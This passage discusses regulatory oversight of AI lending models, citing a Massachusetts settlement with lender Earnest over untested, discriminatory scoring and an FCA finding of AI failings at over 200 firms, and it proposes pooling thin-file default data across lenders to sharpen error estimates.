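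Public authorities can force companies to change. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair outcomes, and that it had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by scoring applicants partly on the default rate at their college. In Britain, Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect enforcement. That number suggests that many firms' own checks are missing problems, though it does not show how serious the failings were or how many customers they hurt.

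Regulators could pool results from many lenders to check how well models work for people with thin files. Many lenders buy similar models, and each may have only 400 thin-file borrowers to test them on. A regulator that collected results from 30 such lenders would have 12,000. If the models behave in much the same way at each lender, the margin of error on the default rate would fall from 2.7 percentage points to about 0.5. The regulator could then easily detect a true default rate of 6% where the model predicted 8%.
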